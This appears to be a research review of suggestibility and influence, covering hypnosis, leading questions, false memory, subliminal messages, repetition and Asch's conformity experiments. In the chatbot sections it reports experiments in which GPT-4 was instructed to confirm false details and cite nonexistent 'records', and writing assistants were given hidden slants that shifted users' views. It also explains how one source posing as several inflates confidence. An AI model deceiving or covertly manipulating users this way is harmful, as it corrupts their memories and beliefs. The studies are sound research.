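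Direct tests correlated with each other at .62 on average and indirect tests at .73, but direct tests correlated with indirect tests at only .07. Someone who responds well to hypnosis will therefore probably respond to similar suggestions without it, but a hypnosis score barely predicts who will give in to leading questions. Other evidence supports this distinction. More intelligent people tend to score lower on interrogative suggestibility, whereas intelligence is unrelated to direct suggestibility. Patients with dissociative disorders score high on direct tests and normally on interrogative ones, and patients with psychosis show the opposite pattern.

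The .07 estimate is less reliable than its narrow margin of error (roughly .01 to .12) suggests, because its 13 correlations come from only three groups of people, 282 in all, and eight of the 13 come from a single group. The .73 estimate is even less reliable, because four of its five correlations compare two versions of the same questionnaire.

*Factor structure of suggestibility revisited* (Polczyk, 2016) reports a study of 118 young adults in Poland who took two direct tests of suggestibility and three indirect ones. In one indirect test, they were told that some written dialogues contained subtle aggression and then rated how much they could find. In one of the dialogues, a guest thanked a host for a wonderful stay and promised to come back. The two direct tests correlated at .55, while no correlation between a direct and an indirect test was larger than .12. A statistical model that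 treated direct and indirect suggestibility as two unrelated traits fitted the scores well.

The evidence for the second trait is weak. People who found imaginary aggression were no more likely than others to accept leading questions (the correlation was −.02), and the other two pairs of indirect tests correlated at only .23 and .27. Polczyk acknowledges that yielding to hidden influence may depend more on the situation than on the person. He also warns that the model produced a mathematically impossible value, perhaps because the sample was small.

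None of these tests measured persuasion in the everyday sense. *Hypnotic Responsiveness and Nonhypnotic Suggestibility* (Tasso, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) used a broader set of nine measures and found no reliable relationship between responsiveness to hypnosis and the other measures. *Suggestion and Suggestibility* (Tasso, 2004), a doctoral thesis with the same nine measures and probably the same data, gives the details for 110 students. They took the Harvard hypnosis scale in class. Later, in the laboratory, their tasks included sniffing bottles of water with labels such as "vanilla", listening to white noise that would supposedly energise them, and judging the length of lines after three actors had given wrong answers.

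For the persuasion test, students read about a woman arrested for arson and chose a prison sentence of one to ten years. After learning that a judge had given her nine and a half years, they could revise their answer. They then read a second case, about a bomb threat. Hypnosis scores correlated at .19 with persuasion, .11 with conformity to the actors and .07 with interrogative suggestibility.

Stein and colleagues object that most of the non-hypnotic tests were indirect and that all of them were poor measures. Results in the thesis support this objection. One of the nine tests was body sway, in which the experimenter repeatedly suggests that a standing person is falling backwards. A Stanford hypnosis scale includes the same test, yet in the thesis it correlated with hypnosis at only .10. The persuasion score is also questionable because it included the difference between the sentences a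 student first gave for arson and for the bomb threat, and some students may have thought that one crime was worse than the other. So the students' results can't show that hypnosis is unrelated to all other suggestion, and they probably understate any real link with persuasion.

### What a hypnosis score would tell a persuader

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in people's scores on one test that goes along with variation in their scores on the other. For a correlation of .07, the shared variance is 0.0049, or about half of one per cent.

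A persuader might give two strangers a hypnosis test and approach the higher scorer, hoping that this person will also yield more. If scores follow bell curves, the last column of the table shows how often that choice would be right, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

| Hypnosis or another direct test compared with | Source | Correlation | Shared variance | Right choice of two people |
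| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another direct test | Stein and colleagues | .62 | 38% | 71% |
| Persuasion about prison sentences | Tasso | .19 | 3.5% | 56% |
| Conformity to a group | Tasso | .11 | 1.2% | 54% |
| Interrogative suggestibility | Stein and colleagues | .07 | 0.5% | 52% |

The persuader would gain six correct choices in a hundred for persuasion and two for leading questions. The persuasion figure is uncertain because, with 110 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from zero to about .36. Even at .36, the persuader would choose correctly only about 62% of the time. The observed correlation was one of three, out of 36 in the thesis, that passed the conventional 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two.

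### The snake and the acid

Low correlations don't rule out that hypnosis gives the hypnotist control over the few people who respond to it strongly. Two experiments, by Rowland in 1939 and Young in 1952, seemed to show such control. Deeply hypnotised people picked up a poisonous snake, took a coin out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands, and threw the acid at an assistant. When the researchers asked them in their normal state whether they would do these things, the same people were horrified and said they would not.

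The comparison is misleading because one condition involved both hypnosis and an actual request from an experimenter, while the other involved only a hypothetical question. People often do things in a laboratory that they would say they were unwilling to do. Orne (1962) reviewed experiments and criminal cases in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* and found the reports contradictory and the question unresolved.

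Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated Young's procedure with a control group. Six of their 12 main participants could enter deep hypnosis. The other six were simulators, who were not hypnotised but had to convince the hypnotist that they were. Simulators hear the same induction and requests in the same room, so anything they do must have a cause other than hypnosis. The hypnotised participants carried out the dangerous acts, as Young had reported, but so did people who were not hypnotised.

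People who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be also performed the acts in Orne and Evans's experiment, so an experimenter's ordinary authority was enough. The simulators may have complied because refusing to touch the acid might have given them away, but these people did not have that reason.

They also pointed out that the earlier researchers had checked only informally whether participants thought the acts were dangerous. A student who reaches for a snake in a university laboratory may reasonably assume that the staff have taken precautions. If so, the act shows trust in the experimenter and perhaps doesn't go against the student's will.

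The control group removes the evidence that hypnosis can compel dangerous acts, but it doesn't prove that hypnosis never could. With six people in each main group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest additional effect. Researchers also can't ethically arrange a real crime in any laboratory, and participants who know this can always assume that nobody will get hurt.

### Resisting a suggestion

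Researchers can study resistance with harmless suggestions. Nicholas Spanos and colleagues told participants that they could become deeply immersed in suggestions and still resist them. These participants then did not respond to 95% of the suggestions. In another experiment, highly responsive people had apparently forgotten something because of a suggestion. They could remember it when the hypnotist told them that a deep enough trance made this possible and that they should go deeper.

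People's beliefs about hypnosis apparently determine much of what they can do during it. Lynn and colleagues report that people's sense of acting involuntarily depends on whether they expect to keep control. This is mostly reassuring, but a manipulator might exploit one false belief, that nobody can resist a hypnotist. Someone convinced of this may not try to resist. A third or more of students in the survey held this belief, though correct information can remove it.

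Still, people who respond to suggestions aren't just acting. Researchers left participants apparently alone with recorded suggestions and secretly filmed them. Suggestible people kept responding, while people told to fake hypnosis responded less and showed much more behavior unrelated to the suggestions. This finding fits cold control and related theories.

### Memories recovered under hypnosis

Most hypnotic suggestions don't change beliefs in any lasting way. Lynn and colleagues describe the typical response as experiencing an imaginary situation that the person knows isn't real. Someone who brushes away a suggested fly doesn't usually believe afterward that there was a fly in the room. Memory is the important exception, because people often believe that what they "remember" under hypnosis actually happened.

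In one survey, 55% of Americans agreed that hypnosis helps witnesses recall the details of crimes accurately. Hypnosis can increase the number of accurate memories, but it also increases the number of inaccurate ones, so the extra details don't help a detective who can't tell which are true.

Overconfidence makes this worse, because courts and juries tend to trust a confident witness. In 23 studies that Lynn and colleagues discuss, people were more confident of their memories with hypnosis than without it, or became confident of inaccurate memories about events they had previously denied. Nine other studies found no difference in confidence, but in five of those, hypnosis produced more errors on at least some measures. A count of studies can't show how large the effects are, and this one combines two kinds of overconfidence. Still, far more studies found overconfidence than found no difference,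 and courts in 27 US states have barred testimony over such concerns.

Hypnotists have also used age regression, in which they suggest that an adult is a child again. Michael Nash reviewed 60 years of research on age regression and found that adults' "childhood" memories and behaviour often differed sharply from those of real children. When hypnotists regressed people to supposed past lives, the historical details they gave were almost always wrong and mostly matched what the experimenters had said about their earlier identities.

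These memories don't seem to depend on the hypnotic induction. In a 1999 experiment, Spanos and colleagues led people to expect that they could recover memories of infancy, which adults normally can't do. Most participants then reported such memories, with or without hypnosis. Researchers can also create false memories without mentioning hypnosis. Hypnosis seems to give people a reason to trust what comes to mind, since those who think it can recover lost memories are likely to mistake a vivid image for one. A persuader could use this to change what someone believes without giving them an argument to examine.

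### Covert hypnosis and neuro-linguistic programming

Promoters of covert or conversational hypnosis claim that a skilled speaker can use suggestions in an ordinary conversation to influence listeners who don't know that anyone is hypnotising them. Lynn and colleagues mention internet advertisements for hypnosis as a way to compel someone to have sex. Their evidence is relevant to several of the assumptions behind such claims.

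Hypnotists don't seem to need unusual powers, although 79% of respondents in the student survey thought that success depended on the hypnotist's skill. Inexperienced experimenters have obtained scores similar to the published norms, and reviews have found no good evidence that any particular induction works much better than others, though the research on inductions is rather poor. Rapport and a convincing air of authority may help.

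Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a covert hypnotist can't use the word "hypnosis" or the expectations that come with it, and the listener hasn't agreed to imagine anything. A speaker could still use hidden suggestion, which does affect people. Tasso's students smelled three bottles that contained the scents on their labels, then three bottles of water, and reported a smell from 1.7 of the water bottles on average. But trusting the labels was a sensible mistake after they had been right three times, and students who responded well to hypnosis were no more likely to make it.

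Neuro-linguistic programming, which Richard Bandler and John Grinder developed in the 1970s, claims that each person thinks mainly in pictures, sounds or feelings, and that a speaker who matches this preference gains rapport and influence. Christopher Sharpley's reviews in the 1980s found little support for this. In 2012 Richard Wiseman and colleagues found no evidence for another popular claim, that the direction of a person's gaze reveals lying. These results undermine the idea that practitioners have found a secret method for controlling people. They don't show that every technique sold as neuro-linguistic programming is useless, since some are ordinary advice about listening and building rapport.

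### Hypnosis delivered by machines

Willing people can respond to hypnotic suggestions from a recording. Piesbergen and Peter (2006), in *An Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Harvard Group Scale*, played a taped version of the Harvard scale, shortened to ten suggestions, to 144 people in Munich. Each sat alone in a quiet room for about 50 minutes while the experimenters listened next door. Participants reported passing 5.2 of the ten suggestions on average, a proportion similar to that of live groups on the full scale.

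The study had no live comparison group, but the 2008 retest experiment did, and found that a recorded induction worked as well as a live one. The Munich participants also rated how deeply hypnotised they felt. Their ratings rose until the third suggestion and then declined, and by the end they felt more alert than at the start. Unlike a recording, a chatbot with a synthetic voice could ask how the person was feeling and adjust to such changes.

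Fixed recordings can't show whether this would strengthen the response. A good trial would give the same suggestions through a recording, a chatbot and a human hypnotist, after leading all three groups to expect equally good results. It would have to measure participants' experience as well as their behaviour, since people may play along with a chatbot too.

AI could make screening much cheaper, since software can test thousands of people at once. But given the correlations above, the scores would be nearly useless for choosing targets for propaganda.

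Software could also tailor the experience to the person. In a 1967 experiment, David Wilson suggested that a room was turning red and secretly gave it a faint red tinge. People who received this kind of false feedback later scored higher on suggestibility. In a 1989 replication, 73% of participants scored as highly suggestible afterwards and none scored low. A second replication succeeded but a third failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Software that controls a screen or a lamp could use the same trick.

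Repetition alone would probably not make people more responsive to suggestion, since average responses tend to fall when people retake the tests. Training is more promising. One programme corrects myths about hypnosis, builds motivation and confidence, and teaches people how to interpret suggestions and imagine what they describe. It produced substantial gains across at least 15 studies, with 25–50% of people who first scored low later scoring high. Some gains lasted up to two and a half years. Lynn and colleagues caution that participants may partly have been responding to what the experimenters wanted. A chatbot could deliver most of this programme, but only to someone who wanted to learn.

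A chatbot would still need the user to expect an effect and cooperate. Expectations, motivation and responsiveness to suggestions without hypnosis together account for between a third and more than half of the differences in how people respond to hypnosis. People respond less if they have negative beliefs about it, and about half of the students surveyed were wary of it because they thought it meant giving up their free will. In one experiment, asking people beforehand to think less critically increased their responses more than asking them to relax. These participants were willing to follow the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could switch off an unwilling user's critical thinking.

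A person who asks a chatbot for hypnosis to relieve pain already expects it to work and is willing to cooperate. The more realistic danger is that someone will ask for help recovering a childhood memory. They would be just as willing, would share the common belief that hypnosis can recover memories, and might come away confidently remembering something that never happened.

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, compare language models to hypnotised people. They argue that both produce fluent responses automatically, monitor their own errors poorly, and depend heavily on immediate cues, such as a therapist's suggestion or a user's prompt. The comparison may suggest ideas about how models fail, but it isn't evidence about their influence on users, because it puts the user in the place of the hypnotist and the review doesn't measure whether chatbots changed anyone's mind.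 The comparison also assumes that hypnotic suggestions can override a person's moral goals, which the experiments with snakes and acid failed to establish.

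## Leading questions, repetition and messages people do not notice

A hypnotist announces that suggestions are coming and asks for cooperation, but in ordinary conversation suggestions tend to arrive inside something else, most often a question. Suppose a detective asks a witness whether the customer lay down when the robber with the tattoo threatened him. The detective seems to be asking about the customer, but has also told the witness, without giving any grounds, that one of the robbers had a tattoo. A witness who is busy trying to picture the customer may never consider whether there was a tattoo.

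### Giving in to questions and to criticism

Gísli Gudjonsson worked as a detective in Iceland before he became a psychologist, and in the 1980s he designed a test of suggestibility for police interviews. He and Noel Clark proposed a model of interrogative suggestibility to explain why people accept misleading questions.

In their model, people give in when they are uncertain, trust the interviewer and expect to succeed. An uncertain witness doesn't remember whether there was a tattoo. If they trust the detective, the tattoo in the question looks like something the detective already knows. If they expect to succeed, they believe they ought to have an answer, so "I don't know" feels like a failure. A witness can give in this way without any gap in their reasoning. Trusting a detective who seems to know the facts is often sensible, but here the detective's question is misleading.

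Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020), in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, gave the second version of Gudjonsson's scale to 172 Italians aged 55 and over. The interviewer reads out a 180-word story, and the person recalls as much of it as possible, then tries again 50 minutes later. The interviewer then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. Some of the misleading questions ask the person to choose between two false alternatives. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with. The interviewer criticises the person's performance and asks all 20 questions again, and the Shift score is the number of answers that change. In one sample of 195 people, the average Yield score was 4.9 out of 15 before the criticism and 6.9 after it.

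The two scores are only weakly related, if at all, and they seem to measure different things. In 2013 Serena Mastroberardino and a colleague asked people after the test where each detail had come from. People had come to believe some of the details they accepted in the first round, but the answers they changed after criticism were mostly compliance. Shift therefore reflects social pressure more than a change of memory. The interviewer also gives no new arguments between rounds, and only tells people that they did badly before repeating the same questions.

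In Biondi and colleagues' sample, the oldest group scored highest on every measure of suggestibility. People with poor memory or lower non-verbal intelligence also tended to score higher. An earlier study by Karolina Dukala and Romuald Polczyk found that people aged 64 to 74 changed their answers about as often as young adults when the interviewer was friendly, but more often when the interviewer was abrupt.

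### What a question can add to a memory

In the 1970s Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer found that changing the verb in a question could change people's answers. They showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. Students who heard "smashed" estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, and those who heard "contacted" about 32. In a second experiment, 32% of students who had heard "smashed" said a week later that they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit", though the film showed no broken glass. This is the misinformation effect, in which something people learn after an event appears in their reports of it.

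A false report doesn't prove that the question altered the witness's memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that many witnesses never noticed the original detail, so they fill the gap with the only information they have. In their experiments, the final test left out the suggested detail and offered the original one beside a new one. Misled witnesses chose the original about as often as witnesses who had not been misled. On this account, much of the misinformation effect comes from witnesses making reasonable inferences from a source that was wrong.

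Warning people afterwards that they were given false information also weakens its effect. Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay pooled experiments on such warnings and found that they cut the effect to less than half its size on average. The effect therefore depends partly on people not knowing that the information was false, but some of it remains when they do know.

More elaborate procedures can produce memories of whole events. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) summarises this research. In Loftus's "lost in the mall" experiment, 25% of participants came to report a childhood episode that never happened, and 35% did so in a larger replication. Alan Scoboria and colleagues reanalysed eight such studies with 423 participants and classed 30.4% as having formed a false memory and another 23% as accepting to some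 degree that the event had happened.

### A chatbot as the interviewer

Chan and colleagues, who include Loftus, tested whether a chatbot could mislead witnesses in the same way. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store, had them play Pac-Man briefly, and divided them into four groups of 50. One group was not questioned at this stage. A second filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. A third group was asked the same questions by a scripted "AI police chatbot".

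The fourth group's chatbot used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When a participant said there was a camera, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have". That participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

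Everyone then rated statements about the video from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five invented details counted as a false memory.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questioning | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with feedback | 1.82 | 1.84 |

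The chatbot with feedback produced false memories on 36.4% of the misleading questions, an average of 1.82 out of five. The paper's headline describes this as 36.4% of users being misled, but the figure doesn't measure how many people were misled. The paper also reports that this chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning, which is true only on the first day. After a week the ratio was 1.8, because false memories in the unquestioned group had risen almost to the online form group's first-day level. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with what they had imagined or heard later. By then even the unquestioned group had come across the invented details once, because the first memory test asked about them.

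The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the form, so talking to a machine seems to have added little. Compared with no questioning, the scripted chatbot added 0.8 false memories, and the feedback added about another 0.5. The first increase is the purer case of suggestion, because the scripted questions gave no grounds for believing the false details. The feedback cited records that didn't exist, so a witness who gave way to it was responding to fake evidence. A human interviewer with the same script might have been just as effective, but the experiment didn't include one.

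The results on confidence are harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence in false memories averaged 1.02 with the feedback chatbot and 0.48 without questioning. But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had none. Part of the gap in confidence therefore reflects the difference in the number of false memories.

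Ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness did not reliably predict false memories, although Gudjonsson and Clark's model suggests that people who trusted it more should have been easier to mislead. How much a person enjoys thinking hard did not reliably predict them either. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories and, oddly, so did people with more experience of AI in general. The researchers tested 17 predictors at once on 200 people, so I would not rely much on the few that stood out.

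In a second experiment, described in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Participants then did nothing further with it, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and each condition had 36 people. Participants were then asked whether particular points had appeared in the article. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones.

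The misleading summary distorted memory less than the conversation with the chatbot did. According to the researchers' abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. The chatbot may have had a stronger effect because people were conversing with it, or because the discussion gave the false points more room, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. People misled by the chatbot were also less confident in what they remembered, whereas Chan's witnesses had become more confident in their mistakes. Everyone took the test immediately, on an article that meant little to them.

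Altered pictures can have similar effects. In another experiment from the same group, which MIT Media Lab summarises, people saw photographs and later saw versions edited by AI. AI-generated videos made from the edited pictures had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited pictures.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People who use a writing assistant may not think of themselves as being in a conversation. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a forum post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to half of these writers that social media is good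 for society, and to the other half that it is bad.

Independent judges found that the assistants moved the posts towards the assistants' slant by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions had moved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Among people who wrote alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant.

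Some writers probably accepted text to finish sooner, since the posts of those who took under 160 seconds shifted the most towards the assistant's side. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes still leaned the same way. Most people didn't notice the bias. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

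Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole shift, because the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving towards it gradually. That isn't strong evidence, since one good argument in the first suggestion could have had the same result. The people who wrote alone saw no arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading what it proposed.

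*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an AI assistant, without one, or after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

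The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote without one did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards.

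The comparison with the list is the best evidence here that something other than the arguments influenced the writers. The list and the suggestions had roughly the same content, but the suggestions appeared when the writer was looking for something to say, and the list did not. Nobody compared strong suggestions with weak ones, so we don't know whether writers would follow bad arguments just as far.

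I think the failed warnings are weaker evidence of a bypass than they seem. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which the assistant completed a sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. That is a reason, and learning that the software favours one side doesn't make it a worse one. The warning should have prompted the writer to think about the arguments the assistant left out, but apparently it didn't.

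Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but suggested several possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. In that last case, people still deliberate, but the software has selected the reasons they consider.

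### Messages too brief to notice

People can't weigh a message they don't know they have received, so subliminal messages would bypass deliberation completely if they worked well. The popular belief in them dates from 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films in a New Jersey cinema had raised popcorn sales by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. He later admitted that he had too little data to mean anything.

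Laboratory experiments have found modest effects from messages people don't notice. Psychologists call the method priming, because one stimulus affects the response to a later one. In 1996 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had people classify words within a fixed, very short interval, and showed that a word they couldn't consciously see affected how often they misclassified the next one. The effect was reliable, but it largely disappeared when the gap between the two words exceeded about a tenth of a second.

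Messages people do not notice seem to affect their choices only when they already have a relevant motive. Johan Karremans and colleagues repeatedly flashed the name of a brand of iced tea for 23 milliseconds at a time. This made participants more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were thirsty. The message influenced a choice between two drinks that participants were about to make anyway, but it didn't make anyone thirsty.

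Greenwald and colleagues ran a longer test with commercial self-help tapes. They gave 237 volunteers tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved either memory or self-esteem, and switched the labels on half the tapes. After a month of listening, the hidden messages had produced none of the promised effects. More than a third of the volunteers nevertheless believed that they had improved in whatever the label promised, so the label had more influence than the hidden message.

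Related research used words that people could see but whose purpose they didn't suspect. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and reported that the students then walked more slowly down the corridor. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this with infrared sensors in place of a stopwatch and found no slowing. The slowing reappeared when the experimenters had been led to expect it. In a 2016 analysis, Evan Weingarten and colleagues still estimated the average effect of such word primes on behaviour at about 0.35 standard deviations, but an average of published studies will be too high if experiments that found no effect went unpublished. Subliminal influence is in principle the clearest way to bypass deliberation, but there is very little of it to worry about.

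### Hearing it again

Repeating a statement tends to make people more likely to believe it, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate the truth of plausible trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in every session, and students rated these as more likely to be true each time, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

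In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about 0.49 standard deviations truer than new ones, and about 0.39 truer than they had rated the same statements the first time. These effects are moderate. They are larger than the 0.2 shift in opinion that Jakesch's assistants produced, although beliefs about trivia are presumably easier to change than views about social media. A statement's rating can rise this much and still be well on the "false" side of the scale, so repetition makes a claim seem truer without necessarily making anyone believe it.

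In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition, using statements such as the false claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Repetition raised truth ratings even when participants could correctly answer a question about the same fact. They seem to have relied partly on the statement's familiarity instead of checking it against what they knew.

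The effect of repetition is the clearest case of influence without deliberation among the effects described here. The experimenter repeats a statement in the same words and offers no argument for it. The repetition adds no evidence either, because the experimenter chose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth. People swayed by leading questions can at least say that they trusted the interviewer, and biased AI assistants give reasons. Outside the laboratory, familiarity may be a fair guide, because people probably hear true statements more often than any particular false one. But people who already know what a sari is have little reason to rely on familiarity when judging a statement about what one is.

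In 2017 Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg explained the effect to participants and asked them to guard against it. This warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Repetition may also have contributed to the results with chatbots. When Chan's chatbot confirmed the answer about the security camera, it mentioned the robbers' car again and then referred to their vehicle, so the witness encountered the false detail three times in about a minute. Testing a chatbot that confirmed answers without restating the details would show how much of the influence came from repetition.

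## Conformity to groups of people and groups of machines

Conformity means changing an answer or action to match a group, whatever the reason. It can be sensible, because hearing a claim from several people, unlike hearing one source repeat it, often adds evidence that it is true. Most conformity experiments are also experiments on deception, because the researchers staged the group's agreement. They are therefore a useful guide to how several chatbots, or one chatbot using several names, might influence a person who takes them for a crowd.

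### Why agreement persuades

Suppose a patient has no idea whether he can safely drink grapefruit juice with his tablets, so he starts with even odds. He asks someone who gets such questions right 70% of the time, and she says yes. She would say yes in 70 of 100 cases where the juice is safe and in 30 of 100 where it isn't, so the odds that it is safe are now 7 to 3. If someone equally reliable works out the answer separately and also says yes, that multiplies the odds by 7/3 again. After five such answers, the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1.

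But perhaps the other four looked up what the first person had written online. They would have said yes whether or not she was right, so their answers add no evidence and the odds are still 7 to 3.

| Separate sources behind five matching answers | Odds that the answer is right | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

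In every row, the patient hears five people say yes. Most real groups fall between the extremes, because friends read the same newspapers and doctors learn from the same textbooks. Anyone who can make one source look like five can raise a patient's confidence from 70% to 98.6% without giving a reason.

Selecting which answers to report has a similar effect. If the juice is unsafe, about 15 of every 50 people with this record will say it is safe. Someone who asks 50 people and passes on only five of the answers that say "safe" has deceived the patient, even though all five people answered honestly and independently.

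### Asch's eighteen trials

In the early 1950s many psychologists thought of group influence as a form of suggestion. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) traces this idea to Hippolyte Bernheim, a French physician who held that hypnosis was an extreme form of a normal process. Researchers asked students for their opinions, told them what experts or a large majority thought, and found that many opinions shifted. Asch suspected that the students were giving the answers they thought good subjects should give. He wanted a question whose answer subjects could see for themselves.

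In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), seven to nine male students sat in two rows in a classroom, and the experimenter put two cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One card had a single line and the other had three numbered lines. The experimenter asked each student in turn to call out the number of the matching line. All but one were confederates who had rehearsed their answers. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else before he spoke. Asch told the confederates not to argue, stare at the subject or act surprised at his answers.

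The 18 trials consisted of nine comparisons that the experimenter showed twice without a break. Lengths in the table are in inches.

| Trials | Line to match | Line the majority chose | Majority's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 2 and 11 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 and 12 | 3 | 3¾ | +¾ |
| 4 and 13 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 and 14 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 6 and 15 | 3 | 4¼ | +1¼ |
| 7 and 16 | 8 | 6¾ | −1¼ |
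| 8 and 17 | 5 | 6½ | +1½ |
| 9 and 18 | 8 | 6¼ | −1¾ |

Everyone agreed for the first two rounds, so the subject had no reason to expect anything unusual. Then the other students said, one after another, that a three-inch line matched a line 25% longer. They answered correctly in six rounds to make the majority seem trustworthy.

People who judge these lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. On average, Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of the 12 rounds where the majority was wrong. This is the share of answers that conformed, not the share of people. About three quarters of the subjects gave in at least once, and a few did so nearly every time.

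Asch interviewed every participant afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some hadn't wanted to spoil the results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some general defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Many suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but went along anyway. All those who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

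### Changing the size and unanimity of the group

Asch varied the number of confederates from one to 15. A single confederate had hardly any effect, two had a noticeable effect, and three had nearly as much as any larger number.

These results fit poorly with the best-known rule about group size. In 1981 the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed that each person added to a group increases its impact, but by less than the previous person did. His formula is impact = *s* × *N*ᵗ, where *N* is the number of people, *s* reflects how important and how close they are, and *t* is less than 1. If *t* is 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one person, and nine people have three times the impact.

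The last column of the table shows what the rule would predict with an exponent of 0.5 if errors were proportional to impact. The predictions are scaled to match Asch's result for three opponents.

| Opponents | Errors in Asch's experiment | Errors if they followed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% | 18% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 26% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 37% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 49% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 71% |

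No other exponent below one would fit either. Errors rose almost ninefold as the number of opponents went from one to three, which needs an exponent of about 2, and then stopped rising. The rule could still hold if it describes the pressure a person feels, and people yield only when that pressure outweighs what they can see. That is plausible, but then a count of errors can't test the rule unless someone also measures the pressure. Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod later proposed an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and this is closer to what Asch saw.

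The group's unanimity mattered more than its size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors. They felt warmly towards this partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

A truthful partner means the subject is not alone in disagreeing, but also gives the subject evidence for the right answer, so Asch also tried dissenters who were wrong. In some sessions the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a wrong line closer to the right length. This reduced the majority's effect by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. In other sessions the dissenter chose the worst line and the majority chose the closer one, and errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner.

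One man who gave a worse answer than the rest of the group thus freed the subject almost completely from its influence. He never chose the correct line, so he can't have helped by providing evidence for it. He may have made disagreement less embarrassing or shown the subject that others in the group could badly misjudge a line. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

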